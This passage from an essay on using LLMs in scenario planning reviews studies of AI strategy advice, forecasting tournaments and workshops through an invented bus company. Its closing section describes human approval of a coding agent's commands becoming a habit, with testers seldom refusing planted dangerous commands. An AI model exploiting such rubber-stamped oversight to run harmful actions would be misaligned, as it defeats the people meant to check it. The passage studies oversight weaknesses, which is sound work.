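A bland version might read:

> By 2045, ambitious restrictions on cars have encouraged record numbers of people in the region to take the bus. Buses are still crowded at peak times, but new solutions and close cooperation are making the region greener and better connected for everyone.

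A useful version might read:

> The city has charged drivers since 2032, and the charge is highest between seven and nine in the morning. The company now carries 18 million passengers a year, up from 10 million in 2026, and most of the new passengers want to travel in those two hours. By ten o'clock, half the company's buses are parked. Samira, a hospital cleaner, waits at the third stop for the 7:40, which is full on most days. She cannot afford the charge, so she takes the 6:50 and sits in the canteen until her shift starts. Two of her neighbours have gone back to driving. A candidate for mayor promised to abolish the charge and lost, partly because so many voters now take the bus.

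| Part | Bland version | Useful version | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal storyline | Restrictions "encouraged" people | The charge pushes new passengers onto the fullest buses, and their votes protect it | An LLM, from the reasons behind the cross-impact scores |
| Concrete detail | "Record numbers" | 18 million passengers, the 7:40, the third stop | The planners' projection and the depot manager |
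| Point of view | Nobody's | A passenger who cannot board or afford to drive | An LLM, checked against passengers' complaints |
| Bearing on the decision | None | The company needs many more buses, but only for two hours | The planners, from passenger counts |

The bland version could describe almost any region, and it leaves out the problem the board is supposed to think about. The useful version gives the directors something to argue about, because 60 new buses would relieve the morning rush and then stand idle for much of the day. It also includes the neighbours who gave up on the bus. Their leaving lowers ridership, but not enough to stop it from being high.

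The same LLM could have written both versions. They differ mostly because of the input, since a model given only the words "high, high, high" has no local facts to use. Both staff and workshop participants can supply those facts. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, which concerns a Swedish workshop on recycling, notes that participants often have information that scenario experts find hard to obtain.

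Vivid detail can also mislead. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* cites a warning by Messeri and Crockett that AI can give people "illusions of understanding", in which they believe they know more than they do. A director may remember Samira and forget that she is invented, or treat the 18 million as a forecast. The planners can guard against this by marking each detail in the draft as measured, reported by staff, assumed or made up, and leaving the marks in the copy the board discusses.

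## Interpreting the scenarios and choosing a response

A board with finished scenarios still has to work out what they mean for its organisation and what to do about them. This involves four tasks:

1. Derive the consequences. What would each scenario do to this organisation?
2. Test existing strategies. How would the current plan turn out in each scenario?
3. Propose options. What else could the organisation do?
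4. Decide which risks to accept.

People can settle most disputes about the first three tasks by argument. If an LLM reports that the invented bus company would need 100 more drivers in the crowded future, the operations director can recount the shifts. A planner can find an error in a test of the plan, and an option fails if nobody will sell the company the land it needs. Argument may not settle the fourth task, because two directors can agree on every fact and still want different things. One may care most about the villages and the other about the company's debt. Neither has made an error the other could correct, and somebody has to answer for the choice to the people it hurts.

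### Deriving the consequences

No published study seems to have compared the implications that AI and people draw from the same finished scenarios. The closest tests concern the consequences of new products. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people worked in teams, with or without AI, using methods that included the Futures Wheel. For a chatbot companion, teams with AI listed 48% more consequences, and their work scored higher on six of eight quality measures. For software that allocates donated kidneys, they listed 22% more, but their work scored higher only on unique risks and effective remedies.

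The kidney result may not carry over to scenario planning, even though an organisation's own affairs are also a specialised subject. Most of the participants knew about AI rather than transplants, and Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team can build on its suggestions. Directors who know their own company may be better able to do that, but they would need enough time. One participant reported that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when the team was under pressure.

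In these workshops, the risks people identified were more systemic and longer-term than those the AI identified. Raters found the opposite in Fröhling and colleagues' study, where the agents' instructions defined what a systemic consequence is. Planners who want an LLM to look beyond immediate effects should therefore ask for that explicitly.

People can also use an AI's list as a starting point. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) gave six teams of young chatbot users a list of risks from AI-simulated stakeholders and five teams a list from AI practitioners. Both groups found an average of 5.2 immediate risks. The teams with the AI's list found more in the second and third rounds, where people work out the consequences of consequences, for an average total of 21.1 risks compared with 15.6 for the other teams. The study had only eleven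 teams, and the researchers counted and classified the risks but did not rate their quality.

The same study shows that values can influence the analysis before the final choice. One way of ranking the simulated stakeholders' risks favoured widely recognised problems, while another favoured unusual ones raised by stakeholders who connect separate groups, such as a parent. The researchers call the choice between these rankings normative. If the bus company's board reads only the first ten consequences on a list, it is accepting someone's judgement about which consequences matter.

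### Testing strategies and proposing options

AI can improve the average option and still lead people to choose the wrong one. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, summarise two field experiments with GPT-4 by Dell'Acqua and co-authors. In one, with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, AI help clearly raised the quality of solutions to product challenges. In the other, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a case that required them to piece together a firm's messy data. The share who recommended the right course was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4 than among those without it, yet the consultants with GPT-4 finished faster and received higher marks for their write-ups. GPT-4 is an old model, but a board that judges options by how well they are written could still choose the wrong one when using a newer model.

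Allen and McDonald also had 34 models play a business-school simulation. The player runs a battery maker for eight years and divides a research budget between an established product, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new technology. The researchers changed the names so that models could not recall published solutions. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's final-year revenue. Several models from early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students, and OpenAI's o3-mini did best. The later GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the students' average. Both models earned high profits but neglected the new technology, and some of their runs ended early because the player was fired for poor results.

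Whether GPT-5 played badly depends partly on what the company wanted. The simulation does not specify whether players should pursue profit, revenue or growth. An owner who wanted eight years of profit might have been happy with GPT-5's plan, but one who wanted the business to have good prospects afterwards would not. The researchers therefore had to decide how to weight these goals before they could rank the players.

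*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models on 13 invented cases. The models received conflicting advice from four executives and had to move money between business units. Many cases had more than one acceptable strategy. The models did well at producing a workable plan, with average scores from 79 to 93 out of 100, but every model did worst at judging how bold to be, with scores from 58 to 70. Each model tried each case only once. The researchers also decided how much boldness was acceptable, so a low score for boldness may partly reflect a different attitude to risk.

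An LLM's general advice is also a poor guide to the plan it will produce. In Romasanta and colleagues' trials, nearly every model, including GPT-5, recommended long-term over short-term performance, but in the battery simulation GPT-5 stopped research on the new technology. Planners should therefore check the figures in an LLM's plan as well as its general advice.

Romasanta and colleagues describe another problem, which they call the "hybrid trap". When ChatGPT did not have to choose between two strategies, it often recommended both, even where they required conflicting abilities. The researchers advise managers to examine each option in a separate prompt, ask for the strongest case for the unfashionable one, and treat a recommendation to combine them as a warning sign.

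### The venture tournament

The best evidence against reserving strategic judgement for people comes from a contest to predict which new products would attract money. Earlier studies had mostly compared AI with expert opinion, which cannot show who is right because the experts may be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found a correlation of 0.52 between GPT-3.5's ratings of start-ups and those of expert judges. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs' individual judgements of business models were often inconsistent, but that their combined rankings resembled those of experts.

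In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) instead used real outcomes from 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered every prediction before the results were known, so neither people nor models could look up the answers. The people and models worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

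Each of 19 LLMs compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. The researchers divided the same 870 comparisons among 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on camera, without search engines or AI.

| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation with the money raised (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
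|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| The best investor | 0.45 |
| The 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| The weakest investor | 0.04 |

Gemini put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, and the best investor 67%. When the researchers merged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who makes the final decision worsens a good machine's judgement. But they only combined separate rankings, and nobody discussed the projects with an AI.

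Some of the gaps are less certain than they look. The difference between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063), and three investors can't represent a profession. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top result in a group that large usually owes something to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. In a second round with 26 other projects, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but the leading models mostly did well again.

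The winner also depends on the measure. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's top five raised 50%. The managers were poor at ordering the mediocre projects but good at spotting the few large successes. For someone who could fund only five projects, the managers' rankings were about as useful as those of many of the leading models.

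The tournament undermines the general claim that judging an uncertain business future requires human intuition, but it does not show that a model can interpret scenarios. Each project had one outcome, measured in dollars within weeks, which the judges could not affect. A scenario has no single correct reading because its meaning depends on the organisation's aims, and the result of a strategy depends partly on how well the organisation carries it out. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge similar limits and note that their task may not have required much tacit knowledge.

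However, interpretation also involves making predictions, and the result is relevant to those. If the bus company needs to know which of three manufacturers is most likely to deliver on time, it has little reason to assume that its directors' instincts are better than a current model's forecast.

### The bus company tests its plan

The bus company has two consistent scenarios for 2045. The crowded one has 18 million passengers a year. The other is a quiet one with 7 million, in which restrictions, ridership and crowding are all low. The full plan is to buy 60 buses now and build the whole depot, and it needs more than 9 million passengers a year to pay for itself.

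The plan therefore succeeds in the crowded scenario and fails in the quiet one. If ridership fell steadily from 10 million in 2026 to 7 million in 2045, it would drop below 9 million in about 2032, when the depot still had 13 years of its planned life left. An LLM with access to the company's accounts could run this test in minutes, and the finance director could check it.

The planners then look for an option that works acceptably in both scenarios. For example, the company could buy 20 buses and build the first part of the depot now, while reserving the land and the grid connection for 40 more. To avoid the hybrid trap, the planners have to say what would make the company buy the other 40, by when, and what waiting would cost.

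Their first idea is to buy the buses once the city votes to charge drivers. An LLM asked to find flaws in this rule might point to the projection in which the city abolishes the charge after four years, leaving the company with 40 buses it no longer needs. A better rule might require two years of high ridership after the charge begins before buying, though passengers would have to put up with full buses for longer.

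Suppose the planners estimate these gains and losses over the depot's life, in millions of euros:

| Option | Crowded scenario | Quiet scenario | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 60 buses now | +40 | -30 | 32 |
| Buy 20 now and 40 later if needed | +25 | -8 | 15 |
| Refurbish the old depot | -5 | +2 | 45 |

Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same scenario. Refurbishing the old depot loses 5 million in the crowded scenario, where buying 60 buses would have gained 40 million, so its regret there is 45 million.

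Each option is the best under some reasonable rule. Buying 60 buses offers the largest possible gain. Refurbishing has the mildest worst case, a loss of 5 million. The staged option has the smallest maximum regret. Probabilities would help, but scenarios come without them. If these were the only two possible futures, buying 60 buses would have the highest average result if the crowded future were more than about 59% likely, and refurbishing would if it were less than 25% likely. Nobody can estimate the chances of a future in 2045 that precisely, and a board might still reject the option with the best average if its worst case would bankrupt the company.

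At this step the board must choose. More calculation can correct the figures, but the directors have to judge for themselves how much they should mind losing 30 million euros and how to weigh that loss against things the table leaves out. Under the staged option, passengers like Samira may wait years for a less crowded bus, but the company could keep the chair's promise about the old depot, which the full plan would break. The directors may disagree about how much that matters.

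### Whether to delegate the final choice

Romasanta and colleagues argue that leaders must make hard choices and take responsibility for them, and that AI "cannot and should not be a substitute". Their experiments support only the "cannot", and only for the models they tested, since a later model might not share the bias towards fashionable strategies. The "should not" depends on who answers for the decision. If the company buys 60 buses and the passengers leave, it may have to cut village routes to pay its debts. Villagers can confront the directors, who can explain themselves and make amends, and the owners can replace the directors. None of this is possible with a model, and if the directors blamed the model, nobody would be answerable. The same is true of simulated stakeholders like Ross and Ross's.

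One reason to delegate the decision to AI is that people may decide badly. Three trained investors with the same information produced rankings that varied from useful to worthless. At the bus company, two directors avoid discussing the village routes, so the outcome may depend on who speaks first. Giving people an AI adviser may not fix these problems. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people judged start-ups. Using an LLM changed how they thought about the problem, but the paper did not find that it made their predictions more accurate.

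Supporters of delegation can add that a machine's trade-offs can at least be written down. The company could tell its software to value an hourly bus to a village at up to 300,000 euros a year. Anyone could read that figure and object to it, which is hard to do with a director's instinct. Csaszar et al. similarly note that before each choice, the models in their tournament wrote an analysis that colleagues could inspect and debate.

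A written analysis is weaker protection than a written figure. Software that applies a fixed figure does exactly what the figure implies, but an analysis may leave out what swayed the model. On five of the seven strategic choices that Romasanta and colleagues studied, the wording of the prompt made a real difference to GPT-5's answers, mostly because of the order in which the two options appeared. No sensible analysis would give that order as a reason for choosing an option.

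But somebody has to set the figure, and deciding that a village's bus is worth 300,000 euros is the value judgement the board meant to delegate. With a written formula, the board still makes that judgement, but earlier. This can help, because directors who set their priorities before they know which option will win have less chance to bend them towards a favourite. It can also go wrong, for example if the formula counts passengers and nobody thought about a village where the only other way to reach a hospital is by taxi.

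Delegation under approved rules makes most sense for decisions that recur and have results that are soon known, such as which buses to send out each morning. The company can compare the software's choices with what happened and adjust the rules. But it will choose a depot only once in 20 years, and most of the directors will have left by the time the results are known. For that decision, the board could agree on its priorities and its rule for handling risk before looking at the table. If the directors then reject the option their rule selects, they should record which priority they had got wrong, so that the owners and the villages can see what the board decided and why.

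## What participants gain from building the scenarios themselves

If an LLM can draft scenarios in an afternoon, the directors of the invented bus company could read a finished set instead of building their own. Many scenario planners believe the directors would then learn little. There is fair evidence that working with scenarios changes people's judgement, but hardly any that people have to build the scenarios themselves for this to happen. The few workshop studies with AI can't resolve the question because they are too small or compare the wrong things.

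### Why a finished report may change nothing

Wack thought that every manager and every company acts on a mental model of the world, built up from experience. He found that Nippon Steel in Japan and Usinor in France saw the steel market differently, and that each behaved sensibly given its view. Scenarios that don't change this model are "like water on a stone". When most of Shell's decision centres failed to act on the 1972 scenarios, his team shifted its aim from producing a good document to changing what managers took for granted, such as the belief that demand for oil would grow steadily and Shell would go on adding refineries and tankers.

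Wack left the research and writing of scenarios to his planners. The managers then had to pick out what mattered to their own business and use it to rebuild their view of the world. Van der Heijden, who later led Shell's scenario team, considered participation more important than Wack did. According to *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, he held that scenarios take root in an organisation only if its people help develop them.

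If Wack was right, an LLM could do much of the planners' work, provided the managers still argued about the result. But van der Heijden's view implies that a company loses something when it leaves building the scenarios to an LLM, and that a good discussion afterwards may not restore it.

Shell's history fits both views. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, blame the failure of its first scenarios on a small group of London planners who had not involved enough top leaders. Senior leaders were more involved in the later scenarios, which had far more influence even if they were less brilliant. But Shell also trained people and redesigned its planning system, so the leaders' involvement is only one possible cause of the greater influence.

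Schoemaker and Phadnis's other cases give mixed evidence on the value of having managers build scenarios themselves. At an American city's water utility, the planning team's scenarios went largely unused because operational managers did not know what to do with them. At a transport company, senior managers who built their own scenarios about electric trucks had lively discussions but still hesitated to show the results to the top executives because they seemed too speculative.

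### What studies without AI have found

*Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes a literature with many success stories but few rigorous evaluations. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments, all with students. Two of these measured confidence, and their results conflicted on whether scenarios raise or lower it.

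Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants were experts such as company owners, transport executives and government planners. The researchers had already prepared the scenarios and gave each expert one, chosen at random within each type of organisation. The experts read it, discussed its implications in a group and used poker chips to divide 100 points among the proposed investments. In the afternoon the groups compared their results. Before and after these exercises, each expert stated anonymously whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

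Experts changed 189 of 343 judgements (55%) in the first workshop and 198 of 285 (69%) in the second, which recorded confidence on a finer scale that picks up smaller changes. There was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice in a week often give different answers. But inconsistency alone would not produce the pattern in these changes. After working with one scenario, experts rated the investments that had proved useful in it more favourably and those that had not less favourably. Average confidence hardly changed. After seeing several scenarios, experts preferred more flexible ways of investing.

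These experts had not built the scenarios themselves, yet they changed their advice after a day of discussing and voting. That is the best available evidence that people can benefit from scenarios somebody else wrote. But the experts' advice moved towards whichever scenario they received, so a ready-made scenario can sway experienced people even if it is a poor one.

*Overcoming strategic persistence*, a laboratory study, examined actions rather than opinions. Players in a business game had to change strategy to succeed, and those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to do so, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing.

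Surveys of companies before and after scenario work give less consistent results. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions of Learning Organization Characteristics* (Haeffner, Leone and colleagues, 2012) reports that participants rated their organisations higher on six of seven aspects of learning after the work. But *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* found no significant change in participants' ratings of their company's agility after about four months of scenario work at four companies. Both studies measured opinions, and people who have spent time on a project may overrate its effects.

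*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) surveyed 170 people in ten organisations and found a shift towards intuitive decisions, with more reliance on hunches and feelings. The participants had listed and ranked uncertainties, chosen two for a grid and named its quadrants, but the researchers wrote the stories. *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design* points out that a change of style does not clearly make decisions better or worse.

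None of these studies compared people who built scenarios with similar people who received finished ones, so van der Heijden's claim remains untested.

### Memory and ownership in Borås

*Co-Creating the Future with AI* comes closer to addressing the question. It describes a one-day workshop on the future of recycling with ten managers of a municipal energy and environment company in Borås, Sweden. The researchers had used ChatGPT 3.5 to prepare two scenarios for 2045. The managers split into two groups, and each group read one scenario and discussed what it would mean for the company.

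Each group then built its own scenario by choosing one projection for each of seven themes, such as energy prices and who handles the waste, and naming the combination. A facilitator turned the choices into a prompt, and ChatGPT wrote a first draft while the managers attended a talk. Afterwards the facilitators and managers revised the drafts and worked out the consequences. In one draft, ChatGPT described a trend as good news, but some managers thought it was bad, which started a discussion. A faulty draft can therefore be useful if it leads people to state their assumptions.

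In the following weeks, six of the ten managers answered a survey. They rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Average of six answers |
|---|---|
| The workshop gave me new perspectives on the future | 4.0 |
| By creating a scenario, I started to feel ownership of it | 3.8 |
| The method was clear and easy to understand | 3.5 |
| Using ChatGPT added value | 4.3 |

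Five managers answered 4 on ownership and one answered 3, an average of 3.8. But the survey covered only the scenario they had helped to create, not the ready-made ones, and there was no control group of managers who had only received finished scenarios. The score could therefore reflect the choice of projections, the discussion afterwards or just an enjoyable day with colleagues. The four managers who did not reply may have felt differently.

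The results on memory are no clearer. The five respondents who said which scenario they had built rated their memory of it at 3.8 on average, and their memory of the other three at 3.4. But four of the five had built the same scenario, "EU's most sustainable circular city", and no respondent rated their memory of any other scenario higher, including the manager who had built the competing one. The scenario's cheerful name may have affected their memory more than who built it. The ratings also show only how well people thought they remembered. One manager wrote "Almost nothing" when asked what they recalled of the scenarios they had worked with.

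The researchers also wanted to know whether people would favour their own scenario. Three of the six respondents thought theirs captured the future best, and the paper concludes that creating a scenario does not bias people towards it. The survey is too small to show a bias or to rule one out. With four scenarios to choose from, random choice would lead one person in four to pick their own, so three in six is twice the expected share, but a result at least that high would still occur by chance about one time in six. The question matters because a director who grows attached to one future may prepare badly for the others.

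### More ideas and a better-liked workshop

*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) included a group that worked without AI. Thirty-two managers from three Taiwanese firms took part in four-hour scenario workshops. The ten managers from one firm used whiteboards and sticky notes. The 22 from the other two used a tool built on Google's Gemini, which structured the brainstorming, wrote the scenarios and suggested questions for analysis.

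The managers who worked with AI rated the workshop higher than those without it, both as an efficient use of time (4.41 against 3.40) and for its structure (4.64 against 3.60). All the workshops lasted four hours, so the managers felt they had spent their time better, but AI didn't save them any. They were also somewhat more satisfied with the insights (4.27 against 3.80). Wu reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.040), but the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.10.

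The firm without AI listed 14 driving forces, or candidate key factors, and 7 strategic options. The two firms with AI averaged 25.5 forces and 12.5 options. The published standard deviations imply individual counts of 23 and 28 forces, and 11 and 14 options. Each workshop produced one list of each kind, so each comparison rests on three numbers.

Wu tested the differences with an F statistic, which divides the variation between the two conditions by the variation within them. The published figures for driving forces give

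F = (⅔ × 11.5²) / 3.54² ≈ 88.2 / 12.5 ≈ 7.1,

where 11.5 is the difference between the averages, 3.54 is the standard deviation of the two AI firms, and ⅔ adjusts for having one firm on one side and two on the other. The same calculation gives about 4.5 for options. Wu's paper has 16.53 and 9.78. With only three lists, F would have to exceed 161 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The corrected p-values are about 0.23 and 0.28, so neither difference is significant.

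AI may well have lengthened the lists, as it did in the brainstorming experiments by Govers and colleagues. But the lists came from three firms facing different problems, and their lengths could easily have differed this much without AI.

Wu used the same decision-style questionnaire as Bodin and colleagues. "Rational" means comparing alternatives logically, "dependent" means seeking advice, "avoidant" means putting decisions off, and "spontaneous" means deciding on the spur of the moment.

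| Style | Without AI, before and after | With AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.82 → 2.89 | 3.79 → 3.51 |
| Intuitive | 2.88 → 3.95 | 2.91 → 4.18 |
| Dependent | 2.95 → 3.68 | 2.89 → 3.91 |
| Avoidant | 2.41 → 1.75 | 2.38 → 1.55 |
| Spontaneous | 2.58 → 1.91 | 2.55 → 1.62 |

Most of the shifts were similar with and without AI. The exception was the rational style, which fell much less with AI, and Wu concludes that AI helps managers stay analytical while they become more intuitive. But everyone without AI worked at the same company and took part in the same workshop, so we can't separate the effect of AI from that of the firm. A single persuasive colleague could have influenced all ten. It is also hard to believe that four hours changed anyone's habits by a full point, and the answers may describe how people felt that day.

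At least one of the published results cannot be right. For the avoidant style without AI, Wu reports a t statistic (the average change divided by its margin of uncertainty) of 3.98, but with the published standard deviations it could be at most about 3.7. This error and those in the F statistics are reasons to treat all the results as provisional. The most secure finding is that managers liked the AI workshop better, because the published averages support it, but it too compares only three firms.

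### When AI does too much of the thinking

A larger experiment suggests that people can use AI too much as well as too little. In *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni (2026) randomly divided 252 professionals into four groups of 63 and asked them to propose extensions to a new vacuum cleaner. One group went straight to the task. The other three first imagined the company's next ten years, one group working alone, one using 5 to 15 exchanges with ChatGPT, and one using at least 16. Three experts scored the proposals from 3 to 9 for business potential, originality and feasibility.

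| Preparation | Average score | 
|---|---|
| None | 5.10 |
| Imagined the future alone | 6.25 |
| Imagined it with 5 to 15 exchanges | 7.20 |
| Imagined it with 16 or more exchanges | 5.35 |

Thinking about the future helped, and some assistance from ChatGPT helped more, but nearly all of the benefit disappeared with heavy use. Many heavy users said they felt overwhelmed by the amount of information or could not fit it together, while people without AI more often said they had stuck to their first ideas.

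Cristofaro and colleagues attribute the pattern to cognitive engagement, the mental effort people put into the task, which they measured by time spent. People worked for an average of 61 minutes with moderate use of ChatGPT, 45 with heavy use and 34 without it. Time is a crude measure of effort, particularly because the people with AI worked online and had to document their chats, while the others wrote on paper. But handling the software cannot fully explain the differences in time, because heavy users had more exchanges to get through and still finished sooner than moderate users.

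Several p-values in the paper do not match the figures beside them. For example, an effect of 0.81 with a standard error of 0.28 should give a p-value of about 0.004, not the reported 0.045. The gaps between the groups' scores are large enough to hold despite such errors, but the claim that engagement caused those gaps is less certain.

The researchers also required the heavy users to have at least 16 exchanges, whereas at work most people would stop once they had what they needed. The experiment took place in September 2023, and a current model might provide as much help in three exchanges as ChatGPT then did in ten. For both reasons, 15 exchanges is a poor limit for planners to adopt. The more useful finding is that people who consulted AI a great deal while imagining the future went on to have worse ideas of their own.

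Two smaller projects tested AI tools in scenario workshops but did not measure what participants learned. To compare the usefulness of three AI tools, Coppoletta, Bechthold and Filice (2026) had 18 students on a master's course run by the Bavarian Foresight Institute work in six teams on the same case. They report that AI made the process faster. Wielens (2024), in *How can AI tool(s) support the scenario planning process?*, used ChatGPT Plus and the image generator DALL-E 3 in a one-day workshop at a single organisation, and concluded that AI made the work more efficient as long as people guided it and questioned its output. These results don't show whether participants learned less with AI or just as much.

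### Which parts people may need to do themselves

Writing the prose is the easiest part for participants to give up. Shell's managers, the freight experts, the participants in Bodin and colleagues' study and the managers in Borås all worked with scenarios written by someone or something else, so whatever they gained did not come from drafting the stories.

The case for having participants work out the consequences themselves is much stronger. The freight experts spent their day doing this, and their advice changed in line with their conclusions. At the bus company, the finance director might read that ridership falls to 7 million and simply nod. To say in which year the full plan starts to lose money, the director would have to compare the scenario with the company's budget.

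People probably also gain from writing down what they expect before they see any scenario, because they then have a definite expectation that could prove wrong. The freight experts had recorded their advice in advance, but nobody tested whether that helped them learn.

The hardest question is whether people need to choose the projections themselves. Choosing makes them reveal what they consider possible. If the operations director refuses to include a future without payments for the village routes, the others learn about an assumption that a finished report would not have shown them. The managers in Borås chose projections and said they felt some ownership, but the freight experts changed their minds without choosing any.

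Few people in any organisation can take part in building scenarios. The bus company has seven directors, say, and several hundred other employees who will have to work with the scenarios the directors build. For those employees, a day like the one the freight experts had may be the best substitute. The water utility might have got more use out of its scenarios if its operational managers had spent a similar day on them.

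### The missing experiment

To find out which parts matter, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. Suppose an association of regional bus companies recruits teams of managers who all face a decision about electric buses. The researchers assign each team at random to one of four ways of working:

| Way of working | Who chooses the projections | Who writes the stories | Who works out the consequences |
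|---|---|---|---|
| Build by hand | The team | The team | The team |
| Build with AI | The team | An LLM | The team |
| Discuss finished scenarios | Another team | An LLM | The team |
| Read a finished report | Another team | An LLM | Another team |

Each team that receives finished scenarios gets them from a team that built them with AI, so both groups work with equally good scenarios. All teams spend the same number of hours on the subject, and those with less to do read about electric buses in the remaining time. Otherwise, the builders might do better only because they had spent longer thinking about the problem.

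Managers in the same team influence one another, so the researchers must count teams rather than people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference between two ways of working (0.8 standard deviations), they would need about 26 teams for each, or 104 for all four. If the association is too small to supply that many teams, they could start with the two middle rows of the table, which differ only in who chooses the projections.

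Before the work begins, every manager privately records which option they favour and what they expect to happen by 2045. Six months later, the researchers test the managers' memory, ask them to pick out early signs of a scenario from real news items, and check whether the companies have changed their plans. Each team also receives a new problem, such as a manufacturer going bankrupt, and independent judges score its response without knowing how the team worked. The researchers also check whether managers consider their own scenario more likely than outsiders do.

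If teams that build by hand do no better than teams that build with AI, managers can leave the writing to an LLM without losing anything the experiment measured. If teams that build with AI do better than teams that discuss finished scenarios, the result would support van der Heijden, because the two groups differ only in that the first chooses the projections. If discussion beats reading by a wide margin and building adds little more, Wack would be right. If the readers remember as much and decide as well as everyone else, the bus company's directors could just read their scenarios at home.

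## Assigning the tasks and checking the machine's work

Until somebody runs that experiment, planners have to divide the work using existing evidence. Giving each task mainly to people or mainly to AI, and checking samples of the results independently, would probably work better than the commonly advised approach of combining the two and having a person approve whatever the AI produces. In experiments, such combinations usually do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better at the task.

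### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than LLMs. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = -0.23). Combining them helped when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (g = -0.54).

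Researchers found that people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

The three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers as of 26 October 2026 and finds the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = -0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers also tested the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 study of medical diagnosis in which doctors scored 74% without GPT-4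 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The finding is tentative because the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the experiments in which people and AI divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Neither analysis covers what participants learned or who should be accountable for a decision, so a combination that scores worse than AI alone may still be the right choice for a board.

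### Four questions and four ways of working

For each step of scenario planning, planners can ask:

1. Which of the four reasons for keeping a task with people applies: quality, missing knowledge, values and responsibility, or the benefit to participants?
2. How costly would an error be?
3. Would anybody notice it in time?
4. How many later steps would it affect?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists similar considerations, including how easily people can verify a result and reverse its effects. Planners can reverse almost everything in a scenario project until the board signs a contract, so the dangerous errors are those that nobody notices before then.

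Planners can easily forget to ask how far an error would spread. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) points out that people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time often cannot see what each action leads to. A traveller might approve a cheap flight without realising that its short layover could ruin the rest of the trip. Leaving out the bus company's grid connection would be an error of this kind.

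The answers point to one of four ways of working:

- With full delegation, the machine does the task and people use the result. This suits tasks to which none of the four reasons applies, if errors are cheap or an ordinary program can catch them.
- With supervision, the machine does the task while people check samples and step in if they find problems. This suits large numbers of small judgements.
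- With approval at each step, work stops until a person accepts the output. This suits a few important outputs that the person has the time and knowledge to judge.
- With human work and machine criticism, people write the first version and an LLM looks for gaps. This suits tasks that need unwritten knowledge, involve values or teach the participants something.

One project can use all four. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends keeping a register of what the team has delegated, why, and how well it has gone. It also advises teams to set aside time for checking and to make it easy to take a task back, because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more.

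### Why a person's approval may add nothing

Approval easily becomes a habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command, and they agree 97% of the time. Most of these commands are probably safe, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

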